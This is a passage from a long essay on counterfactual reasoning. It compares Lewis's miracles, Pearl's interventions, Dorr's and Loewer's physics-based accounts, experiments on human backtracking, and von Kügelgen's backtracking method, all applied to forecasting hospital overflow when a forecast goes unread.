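Suppose that the season was severe, the director read the forecast, and the wards did not overflow. Among ten such severe seasons, the wards overflow in four if she always reads the forecast and in eight if she never does. If reading never causes an overflow, the four seasons that overflow when she reads are among the eight that overflow when she doesn't. The other four of the eight are then among the six that stay below capacity when she reads, so the chance that the wards would have overflowed this winter had she not read the forecast is 4 / 6, or 0.67. But perhaps all six would have overflowed without her reading, and reading caused the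 overflow in two of the remaining four, say because the postponed patients came back as emergencies. Then the chance is 1. The hospital's figures are consistent with anything between 0.67 and 1.

*Counterfactual Probabilities* states the general result that a counterfactual's probability can be calculated exactly if each possible causal mechanism has a known prior probability. If only the conditional probabilities of observed variables are known, the calculation gives bounds.

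In some models, the observations determine the background variables exactly. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives an example with three variables. X equals its own background variable, Y equals X plus a background variable, and Z equals X plus Y plus a background variable. Someone observes X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background variables must be 1, 1 and −1. Had Y been 3, X would still have been 1 and Z would have been 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. A person who had observed none of these values and learned only that Y was 3 would expect X to be 1.5 and Z to be 4.5, since a high Y suggests a high X.

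A predictor that issues its forecast before the season's outcome is known avoids the problem of bounds. Anyone who later checks a no-influence forecast against a winter in which people read it will face that problem, because the forecast affected the only outcome on record.

Later events can matter in a simpler way, as the bus crash does. Lewis's priorities left open whether it happens in the imagined winter. In a causal model, the crash is a background variable for the wards. We infer in the first step that it happened, leave it alone in the second, and recompute the wards with the ten extra patients in the third. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, states the underlying rule that counterfactuals of this kind hold fixed whatever the antecedent does not causally influence, regardless of when it happens. The crash stays because reading the forecast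 did not help cause it, and the pharmacies' orders stay for the same reason.

### Why Pearl preferred surgery to miracles

In a passage of *Causality* that von Kügelgen and colleagues quote, Pearl writes that "principled minisurgeries" replace Lewis's "elusive" miracles. Pearl's minisurgery replaces one equation in a model, which is the smallest change that makes the antecedent true.

One advantage of a causal model is that it specifies where the change occurs. Lewis needed a ranking of worlds to choose between a miracle in the mail server and an earlier one in the director's brain. The model has a single equation for reading the forecast, and once we replace it, a computer can work out everything else by arithmetic, without the impossible task of searching through complete histories of the world for the one most like ours.

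The replacement also removes a contradiction. If the season and all the other causes are as they were, the original equation implies that the director read the forecast, which contradicts "she did not read it". Without that equation, "unread" is a value assigned to a variable, and there is no need to ask which law of nature was violated. The deputy's inference also fails, because the model no longer contains the equation that links an unread forecast to the season. Pearl says that his interpretation suppresses backtracking.

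The choice that Lewis used his priorities to settle partly remains, because the person who writes the model makes it when deciding which variables to include. If the hospital model had a separate variable for whether the director is at work, we could intervene on her presence or on her reading. As with the conference trip, keeping her away could give a different forecast from destroying the message. A designer therefore has to specify exactly what the intervention acts on, even though the method makes it easy to write only "unread".

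Philosophers also objected that the equations already have causes on one side and effects on the other, so Lewis could not use them to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, as he hoped to do. Glynn's *Of Miracles and Interventions* makes a similar objection to James Woodward, who defines causation in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causation. Glynn argues that a causal model can avoid this circle by using Lewis's miracles to make its antecedents true, and that it performs just as well when it does. The circle matters to someone who wants to know what causation is, but much less to the designer of a predictor, who can take it as known that flu fills beds. The designer needs to know whether interventions and miracles give different forecasts, and for the unread message they give the same one.

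Causal models and Lewis's analysis differ on antecedents that contain an "or". Lewis's analysis covers any antecedent, but a causal model has no single equation change for "had X been x1 or x2". Pearl acknowledges this in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* (2017) and extends his method to such cases with imaging, which shifts probability from each possible world to others. The difference matters for no-influence forecasts because a forecast can have no effect in more than one way. The director might never open it, or she might open it and do nothing. The model above uses "unread" for both, which is harmless only if the wards end up exactly the same in either case. A designer can avoid the difficulty by specifying which case is meant.

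### Which events the forecast may rely on

A predictor may have a lot of information about the actual winter by the time it answers. To produce a no-influence forecast, it has to determine which facts it can carry over into the imagined winter, based on how each fact is connected to the reading.

| Event | Example | Non-backtracking reading | Conditioning on "unread" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the reading | Severe season | May use the actual value | May use it only if the predictor has observed it; otherwise estimates it from "unread" |
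| Other effect of those causes | Large pharmacy orders | May use the actual value | May use it only if the predictor has observed it; otherwise estimates it from "unread" |
| Effect of the reading | Beds freed by postponed operations | May not; must recompute it | May not |

Whether the director reads the forecast depends partly on the severity of the season, the staff off sick and the talk among her colleagues. A non-backtracking counterfactual keeps all of these causes at their actual values, because her not reading the forecast could not have changed them. If the predictor doesn't know a value, it uses its ordinary probabilities. If the predictor instead conditions on the forecast being unread, it can add any cause it has observed as a further condition, but the unread forecast counts as evidence about the causes it hasn't observed. If it hasn't observed the season's severity, its probability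 of a severe season falls from 0.50 to 0.11, whatever the season is actually like.

**Other effects of those causes**, such as the pharmacies' orders, are evidence about the season that the reading does not affect. Suppose the predictor sees large orders from the pharmacies, which raises the probability of a severe season to 0.9. Under do(unread), the chance of overflow is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

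Conditioning on both large orders and "unread" gives a lower figure. Severe winters with large orders and an unread forecast make up 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 of all winters, and mild ones make up 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04, so 53% of the winters with both are severe. The chance of overflow is about 0.52. The predictor takes the orders into account, but it also counts the unread forecast as evidence that they were misleading. Using the actual value of an event of this kind therefore narrows the gap between the two methods but does not close it.

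The non-backtracking interpretation recomputes the **effects of the reading**. In the actual winter, the director read the forecast and postponed operations, which freed beds. Keeping those beds free in the imagined winter would bring the forecast's influence back in. If freeing beds is the only way reading the forecast affects the wards, the predictor would then answer 0.40 for a severe season, the figure for a winter in which she did read it. These effects may still serve as evidence in the first of Pearl's steps. A reviewer who sees a list of postponed operations can infer that the director read the forecast, and hence that the season was probably severe, before removing the postponements from the imagined winter. Conditioning on both "unread" and "beds freed" leaves only winters in which somebody freed beds for another reason, and there may be few or none of those.

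Pearl's back-door criterion tests whether conditioning gives the same answer as an intervention. A set of variables passes for the effect of X on Y if X causes none of them and together they block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Such a path carries correlation that X does not cause. In the hospital, the only such path runs from the reading back to the season and then forward to the wards, so conditioning on the season blocks it. The pharmacies' orders branch off from this path, so conditioning on them leaves it open.

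If the predictor observes that the season is severe, it can consider only severe winters. The wards overflow in 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80 of those in which the forecast goes unread. Under do(unread), the chance of overflow in a severe season is also 0.80, as is the chance that the wards would have overflowed had she not read the forecast, given that she did. Once the season is known, the fact that the forecast went unread adds no information about it, so the two methods give the same answer.

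Giving the predictor more data may not close the gap, however. Pearl warns against conditioning on as many earlier measurements as possible, since some of them introduce errors. Suppose the managers meet on the Friday before the forecast arrives if the director is about to travel or if a ward is closed for repairs. The meeting doesn't affect the director's reading or the number of patients. But a predictor that conditions on both the meeting and the forecast going unread will infer that the director was probably travelling. Because that explains the meeting, the predictor will assign a lower probability to a closed ward and overestimate the number of free beds. Under do(unread), the meeting remains ordinary evidence of a closed ward, because destroying the message gives no evidence about whether the director was travelling.

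The 0.80 result also depends on the season being the only common cause. If the director sometimes reads the forecast because a friend at another hospital phones to warn of a bad strain, then an unread forecast is evidence of a milder strain, even in a season known to be severe. A predictor without data on these calls would again forecast too few patients if it conditioned on the forecast being unread, and the hospital's records would not show the omission.

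## Doubts about miracles and a slightly different past, 2000 to 2017

Pearl's method replaces the equation for the director's reading without specifying what physical event could have stopped her. Lewis did consider such events, and his reason for keeping the past fixed depended on his claim that a small miracle can make a world leave our history but only a very large one can make it rejoin. If a small miracle were enough for both, his priorities would give no more reason to keep the past fixed than the future. Around 2000, critics began to argue that a small miracle is enough for both. Other philosophers gave up miracles altogether. They held that the laws of nature would have applied without exception, and accepted that the past would then have differed slightly at every moment.

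### Gretta's egg

Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, supposes that Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00 and that it has cooked by 8:05. He compares two worlds in which she does not crack it. In the diverging world, a few extra neurons fire in her brain just before 8:00 and she puts the egg back in the fridge. This world shares our past until those neurons fire, and Lewis would call it the closest. In the converging world, a miracle happens at 8:05 and everything afterwards matches our history exactly. Lewis thought this miracle would have to be enormous, since it would have to produce a cooked egg, Gretta's memory of cracking it and perhaps a neighbour's videotape of her doing so.

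Elga argues that moving a few molecules is enough. For simplicity, he assumes Newton's laws, under which the positions and velocities of all particles at one moment determine their whole past and future. If all the particles reversed their velocities, they would retrace their paths. His argument has four steps.

1. Take the exact state of the world at 8:05 and reverse every velocity. Over the next five minutes, the egg uncooks by giving heat back to the pan. Vibrations in the pan and sound waves in the air converge on it and throw it up into its open shell, which seals around it.
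2. This takes extraordinary coordination. Many microscopic arrangements of particles would look like this cooked egg in this pan. Only a tiny fraction of them lead to an egg that jumps into its shell, and these lie scattered among the rest in specks and thin strands. Almost any arrangement close to one of them leads to an egg that sits in the pan and cools.
3. Now shift a few molecules of the pan slightly. They bump into their neighbours differently, the disturbance spreads, and the converging waves never form. The egg stays in the pan.
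4. Reverse the velocities again. The result differs from the real state of the world at 8:05 only in those few molecules, but the laws now give it a past in which nobody cracked the egg into the pan.

The converging world follows this strange past until 8:05, when a small miracle moves the few molecules to their actual positions. From then on, its history is the same as ours.

Long ago in this world, a puddle of rotten slime formed in the pan. It gradually un-rotted and warmed up until, at 8:05, it looked like a freshly cooked egg. Gretta's memory and the neighbour's videotape arose through similar coincidences. Lewis had assumed that the traces of the cracking would be missing just before the miracle, so the miracle would have to create them. Elga replies that the traces are already there and are all false. Apparent traces of an event, even together with the laws, therefore fall far short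 of guaranteeing that it happened, and Lewis's asymmetry of overdetermination fails.

Elga extends the argument to many other processes that we never see in reverse, such as milk mixing into coffee or a balloon popping. It works when a system's parts interact strongly enough for a small disturbance to spread.

### A forecast that nobody read and everybody remembers

Reading a message also involves irreversible processes, so Elga's reasoning should apply to the director. In the converging version of her winter, she does not read the forecast on Monday morning, but a few minutes later everything is exactly as it really was. She remembers reading it and postpones the operations, and the wards end up as crowded as they were. This world and the lost-message world each contain one small miracle, but this one matches our entire future and the lost-message world matches our entire past. If the two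 are equally close, Lewis's analysis no longer supports the board member's claim that there would have been patients in the corridors.

Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, argues that the converging world may even be closer. Scientists expect the universe's future to be much longer than its past, so a world that matches the actual world's entire future does better on Lewis's second priority. Pruss finds it absurd that an everyday counterfactual would depend on how long the universe will last.

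Pruss also questions how Lewis measures miracles. Suppose Nixon's decision to press the button depended on a single neuron. In Lewis's world, the neuron fires without its usual causes. In the reverse case, it fires and a miracle cuts it off from its usual effects. Pruss counts a miracle as the breaking of lawful links between events, and it isn't obvious that a neuron has many more links to its effects than to its causes. He rejects the reply that only one event happens miraculously in Lewis's world but many do in the reverse case. He argues that this reply assumes the difference between cause and effect, which Lewis can't use to explain why the past is fixed.

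Pruss thought Lewis's theory seemed to work because people mostly ask about human actions, where it is easy to place an earlier miracle in a few neurons. If the button sat in a sealed container that nobody could open, there would be no such obvious place for the miracle.

Pruss suggests a reply to Elga on Lewis's behalf. "Gretta did not crack the egg" is a negative statement, and Elga makes it true with an egg that had always been broken. Someone who says this sentence in a kitchen means that the egg was intact and stayed that way. If the antecedent includes this, it is false in Elga's world. The antecedent in the director's case is also negative, and the reply is convincing there, because a person who asks for a no-influence forecast isn't asking about a winter in which nobody reads the forecast but the beds are free anyway. The reply doesn't help with Pruss's neuron, where the antecedent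 is a positive event.

Loewer's *Counterfactuals and the second law* offers a more general repair, which builds on David Albert's book *Time and Chance* (2000). Loewer distinguishes a microscopic state, which gives the position and velocity of every particle, from a macroscopic state, which gives only large-scale quantities such as temperature and density in each small region. The entropy of a macroscopic state measures how many microscopic states would realise it. Loewer treats it as a law of nature that the universe began in a particular macroscopic state with very low entropy, a claim he and Albert call the Past Hypothesis. The converging world began in a disordered state, so it violates this law and Lewis's priorities can rule it out.

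Loewer doubts that this is enough. Even among worlds with the right beginning, there may be a few in which Nixon presses the button, no records form by a fluke, and a second small miracle returns events to their actual course. Such worlds would be extremely improbable, but Lewis ranks worlds without regard to probability, so a single one would undermine his result.

### Keeping the laws and changing the past a little

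Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, starts from a choice that Lewis also faced. If determinism is true, then had you blinked once more while reading this sentence, either the past would have been different or a law of nature would have been broken. Lewis accepted that a law would have been broken. Dorr holds that the laws would still have held and the past would have been different, but only in microscopic ways.

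Dorr's main argument concerns Frank, a philosopher of physics who has devoted his career to defending a simple deterministic law. The law is true, but his opponent Nancy believes that it has isolated exceptions. Suppose the past would have been exactly the same whatever happened at their debate. There was no glass of water on Frank's lectern, so if there had been one, the law would have had an exception. It follows that if someone had given Frank a glass of water, his life's work would have been a mistake. Dorr finds this absurd. He adds that Frank could then console himself after any foolish act with the thought that his career would have been wasted if he had behaved sensibly.

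A defender of miracles could look for an equally absurd result of letting the past vary. The example would need someone whose career rested on a fact about the early universe that, together with the laws, ruled out the glass of water. Laws can be simple enough to build a career on, but such a fact would have to specify an enormous number of quantities to so many decimal places that nobody could state it in the language of physics.

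Lewis had rejected worlds that keep our laws because small differences tend to grow into large ones. In Elga's egg example, moving a few molecules at 8:05 and running the laws backwards produces an unrecognisable history. Dorr instead considers worlds whose initial states are very close to ours. In the deterministic theories that physicists take seriously, later states depend continuously on earlier ones, so for any finite period, some of these worlds stay as close to ours as we like throughout.

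A slightly different past can lead to a different decision because small differences grow. Dorr argues that for each number on a roulette wheel, there are worlds that stay very close to ours until someone spins the wheel, and in which the ball lands on that number. Likewise, for any medically possible pattern in which a person's neurons might fire over the next few seconds, there are worlds very close to ours until then in which they fire that way. If such differences grew tenfold every second (an invented rate), one just large enough to change a decision at 9:00 would have been 10⁶⁰ times smaller at 8:59.

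Dorr's claim that a suitable world exists for every antecedent rests on an unproven conjecture that, given the present macroscopic state, the macroscopic future is approximately independent of the macroscopic past. He supports it by pointing to the success of the physical theories that assume something like it.

Albert and Loewer hold less of the past fixed. In Loewer's version, we hold fixed the laws, the macroscopic state at the time of a decision and the Past Hypothesis, which says that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. We treat all the microscopic states compatible with these as equally likely. "If she decided to do this, the probability of that would be x" is true if x is the probability we then get, given her decision. An example from Pruss shows why the Past Hypothesis matters. Jonathan Bennett had proposed finding the world most like ours at the time of the antecedent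 and running the laws in both directions. Suppose a dropped egg lies in pieces, and we ask what would have been the case if the largest piece of shell had lain a quarter of an inch to one side. If we run the laws backwards from that arrangement, the pieces fail to reassemble, so the piece never came from an egg. Given the Past Hypothesis, however, a dropped egg is by far the most likely source of broken eggshell.

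The approach has a strange consequence if Atlantis existed but left no macroscopic trace. Given the present macroscopic state, its existence is very improbable, so the approach implies that if Loewer had raised his other hand, Atlantis probably would not have existed. Loewer accepts this because nobody could use it to control the past. Dorr avoids it by holding fixed the approximate history of the world until shortly before the time of the antecedent. A forecaster rarely has to choose between the two views, because any past event it has data on has left at least that data as a trace.

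Other critics doubt that this approach explains why the past is fixed. Frisch argues that Albert and Loewer fail to reduce the asymmetry of counterfactuals to facts about entropy. In *The Entropy Theory of Counterfactuals*, Kutach develops a similar theory and finds that it keeps the past mostly fixed without miracles but fails as an explanation. Someone building a predictor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the forecast depends only on which facts the theory holds fixed.

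### The unread forecast without a miracle

In Lewis's lost-message world, the electrical event that destroys the director's message on Monday morning is a small miracle. On Dorr's account, the same event happens lawfully, because a few particles had been in slightly different places ever since the universe began. Nobody could have measured these differences over the weekend. The same number of people had flu and the pharmacies had placed the same orders in both worlds, so the chance of overflow in a severe season is 0.80 in both.

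Loewer's calculation resembles the conditioning that gave 0.27 for the hospital, because both take the probability of overflow given that the forecast went unread. But Loewer's also holds fixed the whole macroscopic state on Monday morning, including the number of people ill in the city. Given that state, an unread forecast adds no information about the season. A predictor without the whole state can first assign probabilities to the possible states and then suppose the forecast unread. If those probabilities are conditioned on the director reading the forecast this winter, the result is 0.69, the same as with Pearl's method.

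### When a slightly different past becomes visible

Microscopic differences could change what a forecaster observes if something amplifies them before the antecedent. Dorr's world matches ours to any precision that matters until a few seconds before the message disappears, which leaves little time for amplification. The forecaster's observations are more likely to change if the imagined history diverges from ours earlier.

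To see how much this can matter, suppose that in a severe season the weekend before the forecast is busy with probability 0.75 and quiet with probability 0.25. Tiny differences on Friday might change whether enough borderline patients get worse by Sunday to make the weekend busy. The director reads the forecast with probability 0.96 after a busy weekend and 0.72 after a quiet one. If she doesn't read it, the wards overflow with probability 0.9 after a busy weekend and 0.5 after a quiet one. This winter, the weekend was busy.

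| How the imagined history leaves ours | Chance that the weekend was busy | Chance of overflow |
|---|---|---|
| On Monday morning, when the message is lost | 1 | 0.90 |
| On Friday evening, and the message is then lost by pure accident on Monday | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| On Friday evening, and the forecast then goes unread in whatever way is likely | 0.30 | 0.62 |

In the last row, the probability that the weekend was busy and the forecast went unread is 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03, and the probability that it was quiet and the forecast went unread is 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.07, so the weekend was probably quiet. These figures are the same whether the change on Friday broke a law of nature or came from a microscopic difference in the past.

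Loewer faces the same question in an example about a forest fire. If a camper threw away a cigarette that nearly started a fire, Loewer is inclined to think that any fire would probably have started then. He suggests averaging over an interval before the latest possible moment. For the hospital, the longer this interval, the more an unread forecast counts as evidence about events within it, and the closer the answer comes to the deputy's. Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, argues that we should distinguish counterfactuals used for control from those used to reason about evidence, and that Lewis-style accounts go wrong by using one relation for both. For the board, the 0.90 measures what reading the forecast achieved after that busy weekend, while the 0.62 also reflects the evidence an unread forecast gives about the weekend.

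Some antecedents require the past to differ long before the event they describe. Dorr considers a large comet hitting Washington yesterday afternoon. No microscopic difference could bring a comet that far overnight, so its path must have differed for weeks or years. This leaves it unclear whether astronomers would have seen it coming. Dorr thinks we could either still hold the Earth's approximate history fixed, with freak events hiding the comet from every telescope, or accept that we judge such cases badly. Tomkow and Vihvelin, in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Counterfactuals*, make a similar point about John F. Kennedy running for a second term, which requires a past without his assassination.

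The hospital's version would be "if we had never subscribed to the forecast". Managers signed the contract in June, so the imagined history diverges from the actual one before the flu season begins. Neither Lewis's priorities nor Dorr's approximate match determines whether the season is still severe. If the odds of a severe season go back to what they were in June, the chance of overflow falls from 0.80 to 0.50. A causal model keeps the season severe, because subscribing to a forecast doesn't cause flu.

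The choice between breaking a law and changing the past would affect something visible in one unusual case. Imagine a machine that measured every relevant particle on Sunday, calculated without error that the director would read the forecast, and printed this result. If she had not read it, then on Lewis's account the printout would have been the same and a miracle would have made it wrong. If the laws hold, a working machine would have printed the opposite, and someone could have seen the difference on Sunday. A merely reliable predictor, such as a colleague who knows her habits, does not raise this problem because such predictors can be wrong without a miracle. Even with the perfect machine, the forecast of the wards would have been different only if somebody had acted on the printout.

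So for a message lost on Monday morning, the dispute over miracles doesn't change what the forecast should say. The deputy's mild winter differs from the real one in ways that anyone could have noticed for months, such as fewer infections, fewer staff off sick and smaller pharmacy orders. Dorr points out that it sounds obviously true that a different choice "would have to have been because of a prior history" that differed all the way back. Under determinism, though, particles shifted by less than anyone could measure would satisfy that requirement. Someone who wants the forecast to describe a mild winter has to argue that a mild winter is the most likely explanation for an unread forecast, and that the question calls for the most likely explanation.

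## Letting the past change: experiments and a formal method since 2005

Lewis relied on a few examples and his own intuitions about English to show that people normally hold the past fixed. Since 2005, psychologists have asked hundreds of people to reason about small imaginary machines, and many of them reasoned as the deputy did. How many did so depended on the wording of the question and on what the experimenter had asked just before. Anyone who asks a predictor for a no-influence forecast in ordinary language should expect a similar difficulty.

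### A machine with four components

Several of the experiments use a machine with the same structure as Pearl's firing squad. Component A makes components B and C operate, and either B or C is enough to make D operate. All four are operating. The experimenter asks whether D would have operated if B had not.

On the non-backtracking reading, B stops for some reason that leaves A alone. A still drives C, which drives D, so the answer is yes. On the backtracking reading, B could only have stopped because A did, so C and D stop too and the answer is no. The philosopher Eric Hiddleston had formalized backtracking reasoning in 2005. In his theory, the imagined world obeys every causal law of the actual one and otherwise differs from it as little as possible. Since A always starts B, the only world without B that obeys the laws is one in which nothing operates.

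*Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) describes an experiment in which Steven Sloman and David Lagnado tried this structure in 2005. They told participants that D had definitely occurred. 80% answered that D would still have occurred without B, and 79% that A would still have occurred. With concrete stories in place of letters, the figures were 78% and 81%. Most people held the past fixed, as Lewis and Pearl would expect.

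Lance Rips got a different result in 2010. Grosu, Le and Ganea, in *Backwards counterfactuals and the closest possible world*, describe a device from his first experiment in which A and B must both operate for C to operate, and C makes D operate. All four were operating, and Rips asked whether A would have operated if C had not. Pearl's method gives a clear yes, because stopping C directly does nothing to A. Only about half of the participants said yes, and answers to his other questions were often similarly split. Grosu and colleagues point out that a "yes" is also ambiguous, because a person might say it while imagining that B had stopped and A had carried on, which is already backtracking.

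Rips and Brian Edwards then asked a new group the question about the four-component machine, using the words "if B had not operated". Almost everyone answered that D would not have operated, whereas four-fifths of Sloman and Lagnado's participants had said it would.

### Asking about the cause first

Gerstenberg and colleagues suspected that the order of the questions mattered. Sloman and Lagnado had always asked about the effect D before the cause A. Rips and Edwards had let people answer in any order, and most worked from left to right, so they answered about A before D.

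Gerstenberg and colleagues first repeated the later experiment with 40 people, each of whom answered 72 questions about eight devices. The average answers correlated at 0.92 with those Rips and Edwards had collected.

In the main experiment, 320 people each saw one device and answered three questions about it, one at a time, without being able to change earlier answers. Half were asked about A, then C, then D, and the other half in the reverse order. The researchers scored "would have operated" as 1, "might have" as 0 and "would not have" as −1. For the machine described above, the average answer about D was 0.50 when that question came first and 0 when it came last. Another group saw a machine in which D needed both B and C to operate. Everything was switched off, and they were asked to suppose that B had operated. D would then operate only if A had switched on and started C as well, so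 a positive answer about D suggests backtracking. The average answer about D was −0.58 when that question came first and 0 when it came last.

The table counts the people whose three answers together matched one of the theories, across all the devices.

| Order of questions | Matched Hiddleston (past changes) | Matched Pearl (past fixed) | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause first: A, C, D | 36 of 160 | 42 of 160 | 82 of 160 |
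| Effect first: D, C, A | 15 of 160 | 68 of 160 | 77 of 160 |

Gerstenberg and colleagues conclude that most people don't backtrack unless someone asks them about causes. That is a generous summary of the bottom row, where fewer than half of the participants gave Pearl's full pattern and nearly as many, or more, fitted no theory. The evidence that question order matters is stronger. Asking about the cause first more than doubled the number of people who changed the past consistently. This counts against both theories as descriptions of human thought, since neither gives order any role. The researchers suggest that people work through the machine one link at a time and then stick to what they have already said.

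Navarre, Quillien and colleagues, in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*, turned that suggestion into a model and fitted it to data from the same 320 people. In the model, a person who has answered one question treats the answer as a fact about the imagined world with some probability, and the best-fitting probability was 0.66. Someone who has just said that D would still have operated needs C to have operated to explain D, and A to have operated to explain C. When then asked about A, the person can no longer explain B's stopping by a failure of A and has to suppose a fault in B. They compared versions of the model by how well each predicted conditions left out of the fitting. The version with both backtracking and memory did best, with an average error score of 64.6, against 72.2 for memory with intervention, 75.4 for backtracking without memory and 83.2 for random guessing.

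The model also gives a different account of what people do when they seem to keep the past fixed. According to Navarre and colleagues, they always look for a cause of the antecedent, but often settle on a hidden one close to it, such as a soldier ignoring an order, which leaves everything the experimenter asks about unchanged. The board member could be reasoning this way when she imagines a message lost by accident, a small change to the past that makes no difference to the flu.

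### Wording, truth and the hospital's own structure

Rips and Edwards found that people backtracked less when the antecedent stated that a component "had failed" than when it stated that the component "had not operated". A failure suggests something wrong inside the component, while "had not operated" leaves the reason open. People also backtracked less when A usually, rather than always, made B operate, since the unreliable link could itself explain why B had not operated.

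Han, Jiménez-Leal and Sloman (2014), in *Conditions for Backtracking with Counterfactual Conditionals*, proposed that people imagine a different past only when they must do so to make a statement true. They described to 73 students a device with three components, A, B and C, all switched off, and asked them to accept that if B were operating, C would be operating. The students then said whether A would be operating.

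For 37 of the students, A caused both B and C, and B had no effect on C. The statement then makes sense only if A has come on, and 68% said that it had. For the other 36, B also caused C directly, so the statement was true even if A had not come on, and only 36% said that it had. The samples were small, and the second group's preference for "no" was only marginally significant. The hospital example has the same structure as the second device, since the season (A) affects both the director's reading (B) and the wards (C), and her reading also affects the wards directly. By analogy, someone who hears "if she hadn't read it, the wards would have overflowed" can accept it without imagining a different season. "If she hadn't read it, the pharmacies would have ordered less" is true only in a milder season, so a cooperative listener will imagine one. The same person may therefore imagine a milder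 winter for one statement and not for the other.

Lucas and Kemp (2015), in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, distinguish between supposing that someone observed a thing to be different and supposing that someone made it different. Sloman and Lagnado had earlier found more backtracking for suppositions about observing. Lucas and Kemp illustrate the distinction with a smoke alarm. Someone cooks bacon on 90% of days, and air currents carry the smoke to the alarm on 90% of days. Today there was bacon and the alarm sounded. They ask whether there would have been bacon if the alarm had not sounded.

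Their rule is that each background variable in the imagined world keeps its actual value with a certain probability, which they call stability, and is otherwise redrawn from its usual odds. With a stability of 0.5, the imagined day has bacon with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and helpful air currents with the same probability. If someone had disabled the alarm, the probability of bacon would stay at 0.95. If the alarm had been silent without being disabled, at least one of the bacon and the helpful air currents must have been missing. The alarm is silent with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, and there is bacon but unhelpful air with probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so the probability of bacon given a silent alarm is 0.0475 / 0.0975, or about 0.49.

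Lucas and Kemp ran six new experiments and reanalysed four of Rips's. A stability of 0.53 fitted their data best, and they report that the model described individuals as well as averages. In Navarre and colleagues' fits to a different experiment, stability was close to 1 in the model with memory and 0.29 in the model without it. There doesn't seem to be a single value for how much people let the past change that a designer could copy into a predictor.

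When people do change the past, they don't always change it as little as they could. Grosu and colleagues showed 36 adults a box that lit up only when two blocks were both on it, and asked them to suppose that the light was off. Participants were at chance when choosing between pictures with one block removed and with both removed. When they reasoned forwards from a block to the light, 96% chose the picture with no unnecessary changes.

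### "Assume nobody reads this"

None of these experiments tested a language model, and a language model need not reason as people do. But it learned from text that people wrote, which contains both readings, usually with no sign of which one the writer meant. The experiments therefore give some idea of where a model could misread an instruction in plain words.

"Assume nobody reads this forecast" resembles "if B had not operated". It doesn't explain why nobody reads the forecast, and a listener who looks for a reason may decide that the season is mild or that the hospital has closed. "Assume a server fault destroys this forecast before anyone sees it" resembles "if B had failed", and gives a reason unrelated to flu. For a predictor that knows nothing yet about the season, the two readings give different answers, 0.27 and 0.50, though a developer might regard the prompts as interchangeable.

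The order of the questions may matter as well. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning starts with why nobody would have read the forecast, the model is in the same position as the participants who were asked about A first, and it may carry the answer forward as they seem to have done. A developer can check this by asking the same model about the wards and about the season in both orders and comparing the forecasts. It would also be sensible to state in the prompt that this winter's infections, the staff already off sick and the orders that pharmacies have already placed stay the same.

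Careful wording helps only if the model follows it, and a reader can't tell whether it did just by seeing a forecast of 0.27 or 0.50. So it is useful to have a definition of the backtracking answer that anyone can calculate.

### A distribution over changed pasts

Von Kügelgen and colleagues published such a definition in 2022. Their method keeps every equation and lets the background variables change, whereas Pearl's keeps the background variables fixed and replaces an equation. Many different changes could make the same antecedent true, so von Kügelgen's method weighs them with a probability distribution called the backtracking conditional. For each actual setting of the background variables, this distribution gives the probability of every setting they might have had instead. Lucas and Kemp's rule of keeping or redrawing each value is one example.

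The calculation then has three steps, which loosely mirror Pearl's.

1. List every pair consisting of an actual setting and an imagined setting of the background variables. The probability of a pair is the probability of the actual setting multiplied by the probability of moving from it to the imagined one. Throw out each pair whose actual half conflicts with what happened, or whose imagined half fails to make the antecedent true, and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.
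2. Forget the actual halves, and add together the probabilities of pairs that share an imagined half.
3. Put the imagined settings through the original equations and read off the outcome.

In the firing squad example, the only background variable is the court's decision. Both riflemen shot, so the court must have ordered the execution. With every equation intact, rifleman A can hold his fire only if the court gave no order in the imagined case. The first step therefore leaves only one pair of court decisions, an actual order and no order in the imagined case. In the third step the prisoner then lives, whereas under Pearl's method he died.

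The backtracking conditional barely affects the answer in this example. If it gives a different court decision any chance, the prisoner lives, because the model contains no other reason for a rifleman not to shoot. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention two such reasons that a historian might consider, a jammed rifle and a disobedient rifleman. If the model had a background variable for jams, either a jam or a different verdict could explain why rifle A did not fire, and the backtracking conditional would have to divide the probability between them.

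They show how much hangs on this division with their three-variable example, in which Y adds a background variable to X, and Z adds another to the sum of X and Y. The actual values were X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and setting Y to 3 by hand made Z equal to 3. Without replacing an equation, something above Y has to give:

- If only Y's own background variable changes, X stays at 1 and Z is 3, as with an intervention.
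- If only X's background variable changes, X becomes 2 and Z becomes 4.
- If each absorbs half of the change, X is 1.5 and Z is 3.5.

The paper uses a bell curve around each actual value as the backtracking conditional, so that small changes are likelier than large ones. The widths of the curves in effect determine the answer. When the two curves are equally wide, the third answer is the most likely. When X's curve is much narrower than Y's, the result approaches the first answer, and when Y's is much narrower, it approaches the second.

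Von Kügelgen and colleagues list properties that a sensible backtracking conditional might have. The most natural is that no imagined setting should be more likely than the actual one. They find Lucas and Kemp's rule restrictive because a value that isn't kept is redrawn without regard to its actual value. If a temperature of 20 degrees is redrawn, for example, 5 degrees is as likely as on any other day. They also allow the extreme case in which the imagined world doesn't depend on the actual one and follows the ordinary probabilities.

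Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, under this method, models that produce the same values from the same background settings give the same backtracking answers, whatever the direction of their arrows. For example, X may copy a background variable and Y copy X, Y may copy the background variable and X copy Y, or both may copy it directly. In all three models, X and Y always agree, and the backtracking counterfactual "had X been different, Y would have been different" is true. An intervention on X changes Y only in the first model, where X causes Y. A predictor could therefore give backtracking answers without learning what causes what, which makes them easier to obtain from data. But this is a serious limitation for a no-influence forecast, which is supposed to remove only what the forecast causes, because the method does not distinguish what the forecast causes from what is merely correlated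 with it.

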